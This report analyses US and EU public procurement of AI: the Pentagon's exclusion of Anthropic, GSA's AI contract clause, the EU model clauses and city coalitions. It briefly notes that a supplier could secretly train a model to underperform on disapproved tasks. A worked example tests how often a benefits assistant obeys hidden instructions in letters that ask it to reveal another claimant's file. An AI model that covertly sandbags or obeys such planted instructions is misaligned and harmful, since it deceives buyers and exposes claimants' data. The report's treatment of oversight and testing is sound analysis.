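A buyer benefits when a supplier states plainly what its product cannot safely do. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for lethal autonomous warfare, the sort of warning a safety-minded purchasing office would want. If writing such a warning into a contract can help get a company excluded, other suppliers have a reason to leave theirs out. The Pentagon would then learn about their products' weaknesses later, perhaps during an operation.

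In Henderson's view, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA warns that the ruling also makes ordinary licence terms risky, since a contractor that is willing and able to enforce a limit now fits the definition. A military mapping supplier that restricts how many people may use its software, or where, arguably denies the department a function too.

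The majority's definition covers both a company that writes its limits into a contract and one that secretly trains its model to perform badly at tasks it disapproves of. The department can find and punish the written limits much more easily, so the ruling could push suppliers towards the hidden behaviour that supply chain laws exist to prevent.

Many outsiders shared these worries. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. It lists one outside brief for the government, by a fellow at the America First Policy Institute. The number of briefs does not settle the legal question, and technology companies have a commercial interest in controlling their terms of use. The support from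 rivals' employees is more significant because their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

The best reply is that the majority limited its reasoning to a term the department considered essential. Most licence terms are not essential, and a secretary who excluded suppliers over trivial ones would soon have too few left. But the secretary decides which terms are essential, and courts defer to the secretary's judgement on national security, so a cautious company would probably not rely on the distinction.

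### What the contract was worth to Anthropic

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, had reached $14 billion. The agreement was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of its revenue, and the share would have been only about 2% if the company had earned a third as much. Threatening to cancel a contract of that size gives a buyer little leverage over terms that the supplier regards as part of its purpose.

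Threatening the company's other customers was a much stronger form of pressure. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion, the least that phrase suggests, would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement and about 14% of the February revenue figure. The company made this estimate for a lawsuit, and the estimate includes the effect of the ban on all business with military contractors, which the government no longer defends.

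Suppose a defence contractor earns $1 billion a year from the Pentagon and spends $2 million a year on Claude. If keeping Claude carried even a 1% chance of losing the Pentagon's business, the expected loss would be $10 million, five times what the contractor spends on Claude. The contractor would drop Claude even if its lawyers thought the ban was illegal. Because each contractor makes this calculation separately, the Pentagon can threaten far more of a supplier's revenue than it provides itself.

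Within weeks, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

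The surviving designation is narrower. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it restricts contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, so an aircraft maker may still use the model to write software for airlines. Some contractors will not run separate AI systems for military and civilian work, so cost alone could spread the restriction beyond Pentagon work, as can happen with accessibility features in office software.

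Anthropic expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients if the measures stood. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force. No published figure separates out the cost of the surviving designation. The pressure did not make Anthropic change its terms, but the Pentagon got rid of them by replacing the company as a supplier.

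### What rival developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic.

According to OpenAI's published account, that agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, consistent with existing safety and oversight rules. It also limits both of the uses that Anthropic had fought over, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. These limits are weaker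 than Anthropic's because they largely restate rules that already bind the Pentagon. The contract therefore allows a weapon to act without a human decision wherever those rules do.

Amodei told employees in an internal memorandum that OpenAI's "safety layer" was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost the customer, so the remark warrants some skepticism. OpenAI also runs its models from its own cloud and decides which safety filters operate on them, whereas Anthropic had handed over a model it could not observe and relied on the Pentagon's promise.

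Google's terms appear to give the government more control. The news site The Information reported in April that Google's classified agreement permits "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request, which makes those settings closer to defaults than to firm limits.

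It is harder to tell how far the dispute caused these concessions. Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance from its published principles in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's ultimatum. The xAI agreement also came before the designation. However, the public argument over Anthropic's exclusion helped to produce OpenAI's added surveillance term.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, which operates its own filters and so can block a military request in a way that Anthropic never could with Claude Gov. If intent is irrelevant and the definition covers anyone able to "deny" a product's function, OpenAI fits it at least as well as Anthropic. The Pentagon has no reason to designate OpenAI while the two sides agree, but it could do so in a later dispute over a filter, and OpenAI will know that when it next decides how strict its filters should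 be.

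## The US General Services Administration's AI contract clause

On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, GSA published a draft contract clause that would have required civilian AI suppliers as well to allow use of their AI for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA dropped that demand in a second draft in June, and the final text took effect on 19 October. The clause, numbered 552.239-7001, also affects other agencies because they order from contracts that GSA negotiates. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA named the Federal Supply Schedule, which covers some of these contracts, as one of the clause's main uses.

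### Three versions of the clause

The table compares the two drafts with the final text. "No reported change" means published accounts of the final text mention no difference from June.

| | Draft of 6 March | Draft of 17 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions for embedded commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data; suppliers' internal use is exempt |
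| Government licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes set in the contract or order, using commercially available features | No reported change |
| Vendor restrictions | System must not refuse requests because of the vendor's own policies | Ban on refusals removed | No reported change, but the clause overrides conflicting vendor terms |
| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | No reported change |
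| Foreign control | All foreign AI and components banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of models that meet tests of US control | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Bias wording | "Unbiased AI Principles", including neutrality on diversity, equity and inclusion | Principles kept, with a ban on partisan judgements | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; principles remain in a duty to supply documents |
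| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every outside AI provider | Duties pass to developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Penalties | Suspension until problems are fixed; decommissioning costs after termination over bias | Notice and a chance to fix faults before termination; costs capped | Suspension at any time; costs capped at 25% of the affected order |

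The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred an AI system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but GSA did not ask suppliers to retrain their models. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked requests to profile protesters, for example, but could have kept a model trained to refuse them. A government user would see the same refusal either way, so the government and the supplier could have disputed the cause of every refusal.

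The same draft required suppliers to report any change that weakened their safety guardrails. GSA also wanted the power to override those guardrails.

The June draft would limit the government's use of a system to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) counted the removal of the March wording among GSA's substantial improvements.

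Unlike the Pentagon, GSA gave way, probably because it was negotiating with a whole market in public. Suppliers could object together to its published text, while the Pentagon dealt with one company at a time and could replace it. One trade association, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Oracle, warned that the government could lose access to the most advanced AI, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's Proposed AI Contract Policy Faces Resistance From Tech Sector*. Tillipman's objection to making policy by contract applies less strongly here, since GSA held two rounds of comment and a listening session.

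### How the clause took effect

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a policy that replaces part of a regulation before formal rulemaking. GSA's senior procurement executive explains the process in memorandum RGO-2026-01, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). Contracting officers may use new wording as soon as GSA posts it and must use it from a set date. The wording stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule.

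GSA added the AI clause to the memorandum on 28 September, three weeks before it became mandatory (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Formal rulemaking will follow, with another public comment period, but GSA has not set dates.

This method is fast, but the clause applies automatically only to new solicitations. For an existing contract, the officer decides whether to add it and, if so, must offer "appropriate consideration", meaning something of value in return. A supplier that signed in September 2026 could therefore keep its old terms for years. GSA could also withdraw the clause by issuing another memorandum, without the public comment that a formal rule requires.

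According to October announcements, GSA planned to add the clause to its largest set of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule, on 6 November through an update called Refresh 34. It is not clear whether GSA kept to that date. It had already delayed the clause once, in March, when it moved the first draft to a later update, Refresh 32, and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). An agency ordering from the Schedule should therefore check that its supplier's contract contains clause 552.239-7001. If it does not, the agency can ask for the same terms in its own order.

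### What the final text requires

According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, an office tool or a similar product in which a language model is a material feature. It applies only if government data also goes into or comes out of the model. The clause has no effect if the supplier uses a language model only in its internal systems, or if the government does not use the feature.

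The contractor, the company that signs with the government, must pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the model. It must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee them, and it shows compliance through their written attestations and its own records. If safe use depends on how an agency sets up the product, the contractor must provide the guidance and technical means to set it up safely.

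The contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, for example if a subcontractor's staff read government prompts without needing to. It must also notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the system less truthful or less capable. Such a change may be lawful, but failing to report it would breach the clause.

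The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and it may suspend use at any time. The June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. Under the final text, an agency does not have to prove a breach of contract before switching off a chatbot that has started leaking personal data, but it can also suspend use for reasons unrelated to safety.

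The clause takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button or using a website. For language models, this solves the problem that headset buyers face when a manufacturer's consumer terms apply to their staff. Supplier terms that don't conflict with the clause should still apply. The March draft would have overridden a supplier's ban on using its model to design weapons, but the ban would probably still apply under the June draft's narrower licence.

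GSA also defined a new kind of protected information, "government usage context". It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either show how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities, workloads, priorities or methods. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one foreign port could reveal a planned operation, even if no single question is secret. The clause excludes technical information that the system generates about itself. The March draft gave token counts and processing times as examples, but an hourly token count for one small office could reveal its workload. The definition accounts for this by applying to records both individually and together.

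The Danish municipalities had to fight Google for years over this kind of data, whereas GSA has protected some of it for the buyer from the start.

### The liability cap in figures

If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor must pay reasonable decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. For example, if a department places a one-year, $1.8 million order for an AI assistant with 10,000 users, the cap is $450,000. The prices and hours below are illustrative assumptions.

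| Cost of leaving | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting records and confirming deletion | 500 hours at $100 an hour | $50,000 |
| Reconnecting a new assistant to the department's files | 2,500 hours at $100 an hour | $250,000 |
| Retraining staff | 10,000 people for two hours, at $50 an hour | $1,000,000 |
| Total | | $1,300,000 |

The contractor would pay $450,000 and the department the other $850,000. If retraining does not count as decommissioning, the total falls to $300,000 and the cap makes no difference. An agency should therefore list the costs it expects to recover when it places the order.

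The size of each order matters just as much. If the department bought the same service through twelve monthly orders of $150,000, and only the last was affected, the cap would fall to $37,500. For a one-dollar promotional order, it would be 25 cents. Suppliers usually risk losing more in future sales than in decommissioning costs. If the department ended the one-year order halfway through, the supplier would lose about $900,000 in revenue, twice the most it could owe in decommissioning costs.

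The cap limits only decommissioning costs. The government might still claim separately for other losses, such as the cost of a data leak.

### One assistant, from signing to a weakened guardrail

For example, an agency that pays benefits might buy an AI assistant to summarise claimants' letters. The contractor might be an integrator that adapts software for government customers, using a model that its developer runs on servers rented from a cloud company. The developer and the cloud company would both handle government data, so the integrator would have to pass the clause on to them. It would also collect their attestations and give the agency instructions for setting up the product safely.

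One guardrail is meant to stop the model from obeying instructions hidden in a letter, such as an order to reveal another claimant's file. Before launch, the agency tests it with 1,000 letters that contain such instructions. The model obeys the instructions in 20 letters (2%), and the agency accepts the risk because its staff check every summary.

Four months later, the developer releases a new version of the model that is better at following instructions, including hidden ones. The failure rate doubles to 4%. The developer is best placed to notice this, because it can compare the two versions before release. It should then tell the integrator, which must tell the contracting officer within seven days. The agency then has to decide how to respond. It could, for instance, suspend the assistant, block outside letters or ask for the old version back.

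This chain can fail in several places. The developer may never have tested for hidden instructions, in which case nobody knows that anything has changed. If it did test, it may conclude that an increase from 2% to 4% is not "material", a term the clause does not define numerically. The integrator cannot check that judgement because it knows only what the developer tells it. The agency sees only the summaries, and the product's name may not have changed.

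In the March draft, the seven days for reporting a change began when the contractor identified it. If the final text works the same way, an integrator that hears about an update a month late still has a week to report it. The integrator might not have broken any rule if it used its best efforts to oversee the developer.

If the integrator then learns that the developer knew about the problem from the start, the developer's silence would probably be a material violation, and the integrator would have 72 hours to report it. The report could cost the integrator its own contract, which gives it a reason to interpret "material" narrowly.

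The agency's right to run its own tests is the best safeguard against this, but small tests are not reliable enough. Suppose the agency repeats its 1,000-letter test every week and investigates if the model follows 28 or more hidden instructions. An unchanged model would reach that number by chance about one week in twenty, and the weakened model would reach it about 98% of the time. If the agency instead used 200 letters and investigated at eight or more, false alarms would be about as common, but the agency would miss the weakened model in nearly half of its tests.

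An agency can also ask for terms that let it see the change. Under the March draft, contractors had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies access to a new major version for at least 30 days before withdrawing the old one, and 15 days for a minor version. Any agency could put this in its order, along with a duty to name the exact version in use and to report changes from the day of release. Software companies are likely to resist. At GSA's listening session in July, a Palantir representative called the deadlines for reporting changes "unworkable" for companies that deliver software as an online service, according to FedScoop. These companies may update their products many times a week, and reporting every change would bury the important ones. But a developer that tests its guardrails before each release already knows which updates weaken them.

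Models that a contractor downloads and runs itself largely avoid this problem, because they change only when the contractor installs a new version. The contractor can then compare the new version with the old one before the agency's staff use it.

### The order on "woke AI" and the budget office's memorandum

GSA's bias wording came from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that it should not favour "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The order allows exceptions for judgements that the user asked for or can readily see.

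The White House budget office issued instructions for carrying out the order in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had to update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026, which probably explains why GSA published its first draft five days earlier. The memorandum also required agencies to get basic documents from suppliers, including a description of the model and the supplier's acceptable use policy. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to stop enforcing parts of that policy for government users.

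The March draft copied both principles almost word for word but left out the exception for judgements that the user can see. It also made contractors liable for decommissioning costs if the government terminated a contract for breaching the principles. The order called for giving contractors a reasonable period to fix the fault first. GSA added such a period in June, along with a cap on costs and an exemption for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

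The clause keeps much of the truth-seeking principle, though in a weaker form. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. The clause drops the duty of neutrality and the ban on partisan judgements. However, contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles, which the clause no longer lists, and the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

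Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reported that Tillipman welcomed the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they showed how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. A contractor can show that it deleted a file, but there is no agreed test of whether a model is neutral on topics such as abortion or immigration.

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but worries that officials could use the word "ideological" to exclude content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another advocacy group, thinks an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but considers the final version better balanced because so little of the political wording is left.

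The remaining wording is brief, but it lets an agency test a model against its own secret benchmarks, decide that the answers are ideological, and suspend the product without establishing a breach. The supplier would lose sales and might never learn which answers led to the suspension. The same powers also let an agency quickly stop using a dangerous model. GSA could make these powers harder to abuse by publishing the categories it tests and giving written reasons for each suspension, without disclosing the test questions.

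GSA could not remove the requirement altogether, because the order still binds agencies. An agency that wants to enforce neutrality has to write its own contract term and define neutrality.

### What suppliers and scholars objected to

Most of the industry's objections were about who should have to meet the clause's requirements. The June draft applied to every developer, operator, integrator and service provider in the supply chain, including companies with no government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*).

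Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may not know that an agency uses their model and may never see its data, so they could not sign up to the duties or carry them out. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude such models from government contracts, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. It argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model’s authorship." ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) similarly asked GSA to exempt open developers that do not host services. BSA, a trade group for software makers, wanted limits on when the clause binds companies that provide or operate a model.

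Palantir objected as the operator of a platform on which customers use other companies' models. It said that holding a platform responsible for models it does not control was "fundamentally flawed and irrational." Both complaints have some merit, but if neither the developer nor the platform accepts responsibility, the agency cannot hold anyone accountable when the model fails.

GSA resolved this largely as Nvidia had proposed. The final text defines a subcontractor as a company that handles government data, so a developer that only publishes its model is not one. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but must use only "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors. That leaves a gap when a freely downloaded model has a hidden fault, because its publisher has no duty to the government and the contractor may have checked everything it reasonably could.

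The rules on foreign AI changed more. The March draft banned every component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled, including open-source ones. Since programmers in many countries contribute to open-source software, few suppliers could have certified compliance. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) opposed the rule on behalf of companies that sell commercial products to the government.

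GSA's final text distinguishes three kinds of open AI. Developers of fully open models publish the design, weights, code and training data. Developers of open-weight models publish only the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Open-source components are freely licensed parts. Contractors must pass the foreign-control terms down for open-weight models, but not for fully open models or open-source components. The distinction makes sense for safety, because outsiders can look for deliberate flaws in published code and data much more easily than in a file of numbers. As a result, an open-weight model faces more scrutiny than a fully open one, even if the two perform equally well.

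The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the June draft's narrower licence and its protection of suppliers' intellectual property, but wanted the government to own less of the data. GSA responded in the final text by excluding suppliers' own reference material and third-party proprietary data from the outputs it owns. At the listening session, Tillipman had proposed a three-part test for deciding which records to protect, based on whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether several records together could reveal this when no single one does. GSA's definition of government usage context closely resembles this test.

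The March draft restricted people at the supplier from reading government data except where strictly necessary, and required suppliers to log each case. This protects confidential files, but AI developers also use human reviewers to investigate suspected misuse, such as an employee using an agency's account to build malware. According to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), contractors often cannot stop commercial providers from reviewing content. An agency that bans such review should be ready to monitor for misuse itself.

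GSA did not grant all of suppliers' requests. PSC had asked GSA to phase in the clause, but GSA made it mandatory three weeks after releasing it. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, saw many improvements but said that several provisions could still discourage companies from selling to the government. Before October, some companies had warned that they might seek government contracts outside GSA. They would still face other agencies' terms, so the threat is credible mainly for companies with customers at agencies that do not buy through GSA.

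### Calls for a government-wide rule

Palantir also argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule. At the July session, its representative said that if the clause was needed, it belonged in the overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). The FAR Council, whose members are GSA, the Defense Department, NASA and the White House's procurement policy office, writes that regulation.

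In October, industry and legal experts urged the FAR Council to set standards for agencies' own use of AI. No federal acquisition rule governs how agencies can use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). GSA's clause protects the data that officials put into a model, but it does not address whether a model may score a bid or how a losing bidder could challenge the result.

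A government-wide rule would give suppliers one set of terms instead of a different one at each agency, and it would prevent agencies from avoiding the safeguards by buying outside GSA. Formal rulemaking would also make the terms harder to reverse. But it would take longer, and the result might be worse for safety. The Defense Department has a seat on the FAR Council and since January has wanted "any lawful use" in every AI contract. A joint rule could bring back the wording that civilian suppliers persuaded GSA to remove.

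The rules for buying commercial products also make it harder for agencies to learn how a model was trained. A legal analysis in Notice & Comment argues that agencies using AI to help write regulations need this information so that courts can check whether improper factors influenced the result. It calls Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products, "structurally unfit" for this because it discourages agencies from demanding more than a supplier customarily provides. GSA's March draft asked only for existing commercial documentation, and the June draft also protected trade secrets. An agency may therefore receive a description of a model and still not know what data shaped its answers.

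### What the clause leaves out

Between March and June, GSA narrowed the clause from AI in general to language models. The change addressed complaints that the first draft was too broad, but it also meant that the clause's protections no longer applied to other kinds of AI. The final text does not cover software that recognises faces, predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent or identifies people by their movements, unless a language model is a material feature of the product.

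The clause therefore leaves most headset data unprotected. Suppose an agency buys 500 headsets for emergency training that includes a spoken assistant built on a language model. The clause covers the trainees' questions and the assistant's answers, but probably not the stream of head and hand positions, because the headset never submits it to the model. If the developer adds a feature that sends the assistant a summary of each trainee's movements for feedback, the summary becomes government data and the contractor may not train a model on it. The supplier could still use the raw recordings from the same session to improve its other products, unless the agency's contract forbids it.

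The March draft would have covered more of this because it applied to AI systems generally. It could have included a model that recognises trainees from their movements or scores their hesitation, but it would not have covered recordings that a manufacturer collected and stored without AI.

An agency can fill the gap by borrowing GSA's definition of government usage context and replacing "LLM" with "headset". Motion recordings fit the definition because they exist only when the government uses the product, and together they can reveal who trained, how often and how well. The agency would still need to add specific limits on storage, identification and resale, because GSA wrote its definition to protect the government's secrets, not the privacy of the person wearing the headset.

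## Shared contract terms: the EU model clauses and American states and cities

GSA could spend seven months revising one AI clause because it buys for the whole federal government. A city that wants a chatbot for its permit office lacks the lawyers and purchasing volume to do the same, so cities, states and European public bodies have begun to copy AI terms from one another instead of writing their own.

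### Why small buyers share terms

The GovAI Coalition is a group of American state and local governments that share AI policies and contract terms. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, it began because companies hesitated to answer when staff in the Californian city asked about privacy and data use. Staff in other governments had the same problem, and about 50 agencies first met in November 2023.

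Sharing contract terms saves legal work. If a city lawyer needs 40 hours to draft AI terms but only five to adapt a template, 100 cities that use the template save 3,500 hours. Kim and Kesari argue in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026) that clear, common terms also help smaller suppliers that have no government affairs staff.

Shared contract terms do not by themselves give cities more bargaining power, because each city still presents the clause alone and a large developer can refuse one city and keep its other customers. The Danish municipalities got further with Google because they negotiated as a group and a regulator's order supported them.

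American governments can combine their purchasing through cooperative contracts. One state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and other states and cities can then join. Kim and Kesari examined about 600 state AI contracts that EPIC collected. More than four in five came through the cooperative programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials, and the contracts lasted seven years on average. Combined purchasing gives the lead state a stronger negotiating position, but if that state doesn't ask for audit rights, every government that joins will lack them, possibly for years.

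### The EU model clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are ready-made terms that a public body can attach to its contract. The first version appeared in September 2023. The March 2025 update follows the AI Act and has a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other AI, and a commentary on how to use them. High-risk uses under the Act include many systems for hiring, education and decisions on public benefits. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that does not reflect its official position.

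Under the full version, the supplier must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from predictable misuse, and reduce them through design where it can. It must test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and run the tests in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. It must also keep the risk documents up to date throughout the contract.

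The weak point is that the supplier judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A benefits office would want to decide how many wrongful refusals it can tolerate, and it can do so in an annex on accuracy, which the Commission left blank for buyers to fill in. A target such as "95% of letters sorted correctly in each of the city's five main languages" gives the office a standard it can enforce. If the office leaves the annex empty, the supplier has promised only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

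The data used to build and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The supplier must know where the data came from, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take account of the place and people the system will serve. A drafting note warns that these terms assume the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. Many companies that sell to governments build their products on another developer's model and have never seen its training data, so they can only refuse the clause or make a promise they cannot check.

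To allow human oversight, the design must let staff understand the system's limits, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. A buyer can quickly test a stop button, but whether a caseworker with 80 files to clear uses it depends on workload, which the supplier does not control.

Under the EU model clauses, the buyer owns the data sets that it provides or that the supplier collects for it under the contract. The supplier may use them only to perform the contract unless an annex allows other uses, and must destroy them on request and provide evidence that it has done so. However, these terms cover only data sets used to develop the AI system and any others the parties list in the annex. A hospital should therefore list its headset recordings and staff prompts there, or the supplier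 could argue that they are not protected.

Unless the annex says otherwise, the supplier must hand over its own and third parties' data sets at the buyer's first request. Large AI developers would almost certainly insist on an exception.

### The lighter version and the changing timetable

The lighter version covers similar subjects, including risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. Buyers can adapt it to their needs. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objected to the 2023 drafts because most AI purchases seemed likely to fall under the lighter version. He also warned that suppliers might choose the easier category if they could decide whether a use was high-risk. A buyer can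 reduce that risk by attaching the stricter terms to any system that affects people's rights, however the supplier classifies it, although EU procurement law requires the terms to be proportionate to the purchase.

The AI Act will eventually impose many of the same duties on suppliers by law. It entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates. The duties are to start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

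The delay makes the model clauses more useful. Without them, a city that signs a three-year contract for a stand-alone system in January 2027 would wait 11 months for the legal duties to begin. It could wait longer for a system already in use, because the Act as first adopted gave suppliers of high-risk systems to public authorities until August 2030 to make older products comply. Nobody has to use the clauses or report using them, so it is hard to tell how many contracts contain them.

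### GovAI's fact sheet and standard agreement

The GovAI Coalition had members from more than 150 agencies when it published its first templates in March 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari. San José's council had by then approved the coalition's conversion into an independent nonprofit. Companies may take part in some of the coalition's work but may not vote for its board or sit on its procurement committee.

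The GovAI Coalition's best-known template, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, is a list of questions for the supplier about the data used to train and test the system, its current performance, its biases and the conditions in which it works badly. One question is whether the user can stay on the current model when an update arrives. That option would help an agency if the update made its assistant worse at resisting hidden instructions.

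The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes the coalition's standard agreement as a contract addendum with ten provisions, on matters such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The agreement also requires the supplier to submit a fact sheet and keep it current.

Washington, DC, has an addendum with similar headings. Under the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025), the contractor attests that its fact sheet is accurate and must update it every year and within 30 days of a substantive change. The District may end the contract if the new information makes the system unsuitable. A false answer about training data is therefore a breach of contract, rather than only misleading marketing as it would be on a voluntary form. The addendum overrides conflicting licence terms, and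 the contractor must let a person override the system's outputs. If the contractor does not resolve an AI incident promptly, the District gives it ten days to fix the system or show that the system is unsuitable for use.

The handbook also gives up to 75 points for technical criteria, including data, bias and monitoring, and up to 25 for price. A bid at twice the lowest price gets 12.5 points for price, so it can beat the lowest-priced bid if its technical score is at least 13 points higher.

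Smaller governments have adopted similar wording. The City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, a contract exhibit naming Govstream as the supplier, also overrides conflicting licence terms and makes non-compliance a material breach.

Membership figures overstate how far agencies and suppliers use the templates. The coalition aimed to have 200 completed fact sheets in its registry by March 2025. Its slides from that August list more than 50, along with more than 50 contracts in a shared library (GovAI Coalition, 2025). The registry misses some fact sheets because suppliers can also give them directly to agencies. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of public bodies using the fact sheet at more than 300.

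### State measures

California has tried to use its buying power more directly. After a 2023 executive order, the state published rules for buying generative AI. Governor Newsom's March 2026 order directs state departments to propose, within 120 days, certifications for companies that want state contracts. The companies would attest to their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations, and explain how they work. The order also has the state conduct its own review of federal supply chain risk designations. After such a review, California agencies could keep buying from a company that the federal government has excluded, as the Pentagon excluded Anthropic.

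The order did not add terms to any contract. Its effect depends on what the departments adopt and on whether anyone checks the attestations, since a company can describe a safeguard that fails in practice.

Other governments have added reviews before purchase. Colorado's technology office assesses every proposed use of generative AI with a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Virginia has a supplementary form for state agencies that buy AI. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has the system's owner lead the assessment with officials for data governance, information security and procurement, and adds a lawyer if an external system affects citizens. A small town may have only one person to fill all five roles.

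San José sorts purchases by risk so that its privacy office can approve simple tools quickly. High-risk systems need an impact assessment, a completed fact sheet, testing and continued monitoring. The city runs this process with existing staff and no separate budget line.

Few contracts contain such protections so far. Of the 3,771 provisions that Kim and Kesari classified in the state contracts described earlier, 5.3% dealt with transparency, including audit rights and reporting. They point to Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on bias testing or independent audits. Such terms might have exposed the system's 93% false-positive rate sooner, but only if the state had used them.

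### How often suppliers cooperate

The best evidence on how cities buy AI comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. Three had changed their purchasing process specifically for AI, and most planned to use only selected items from GovAI's templates.

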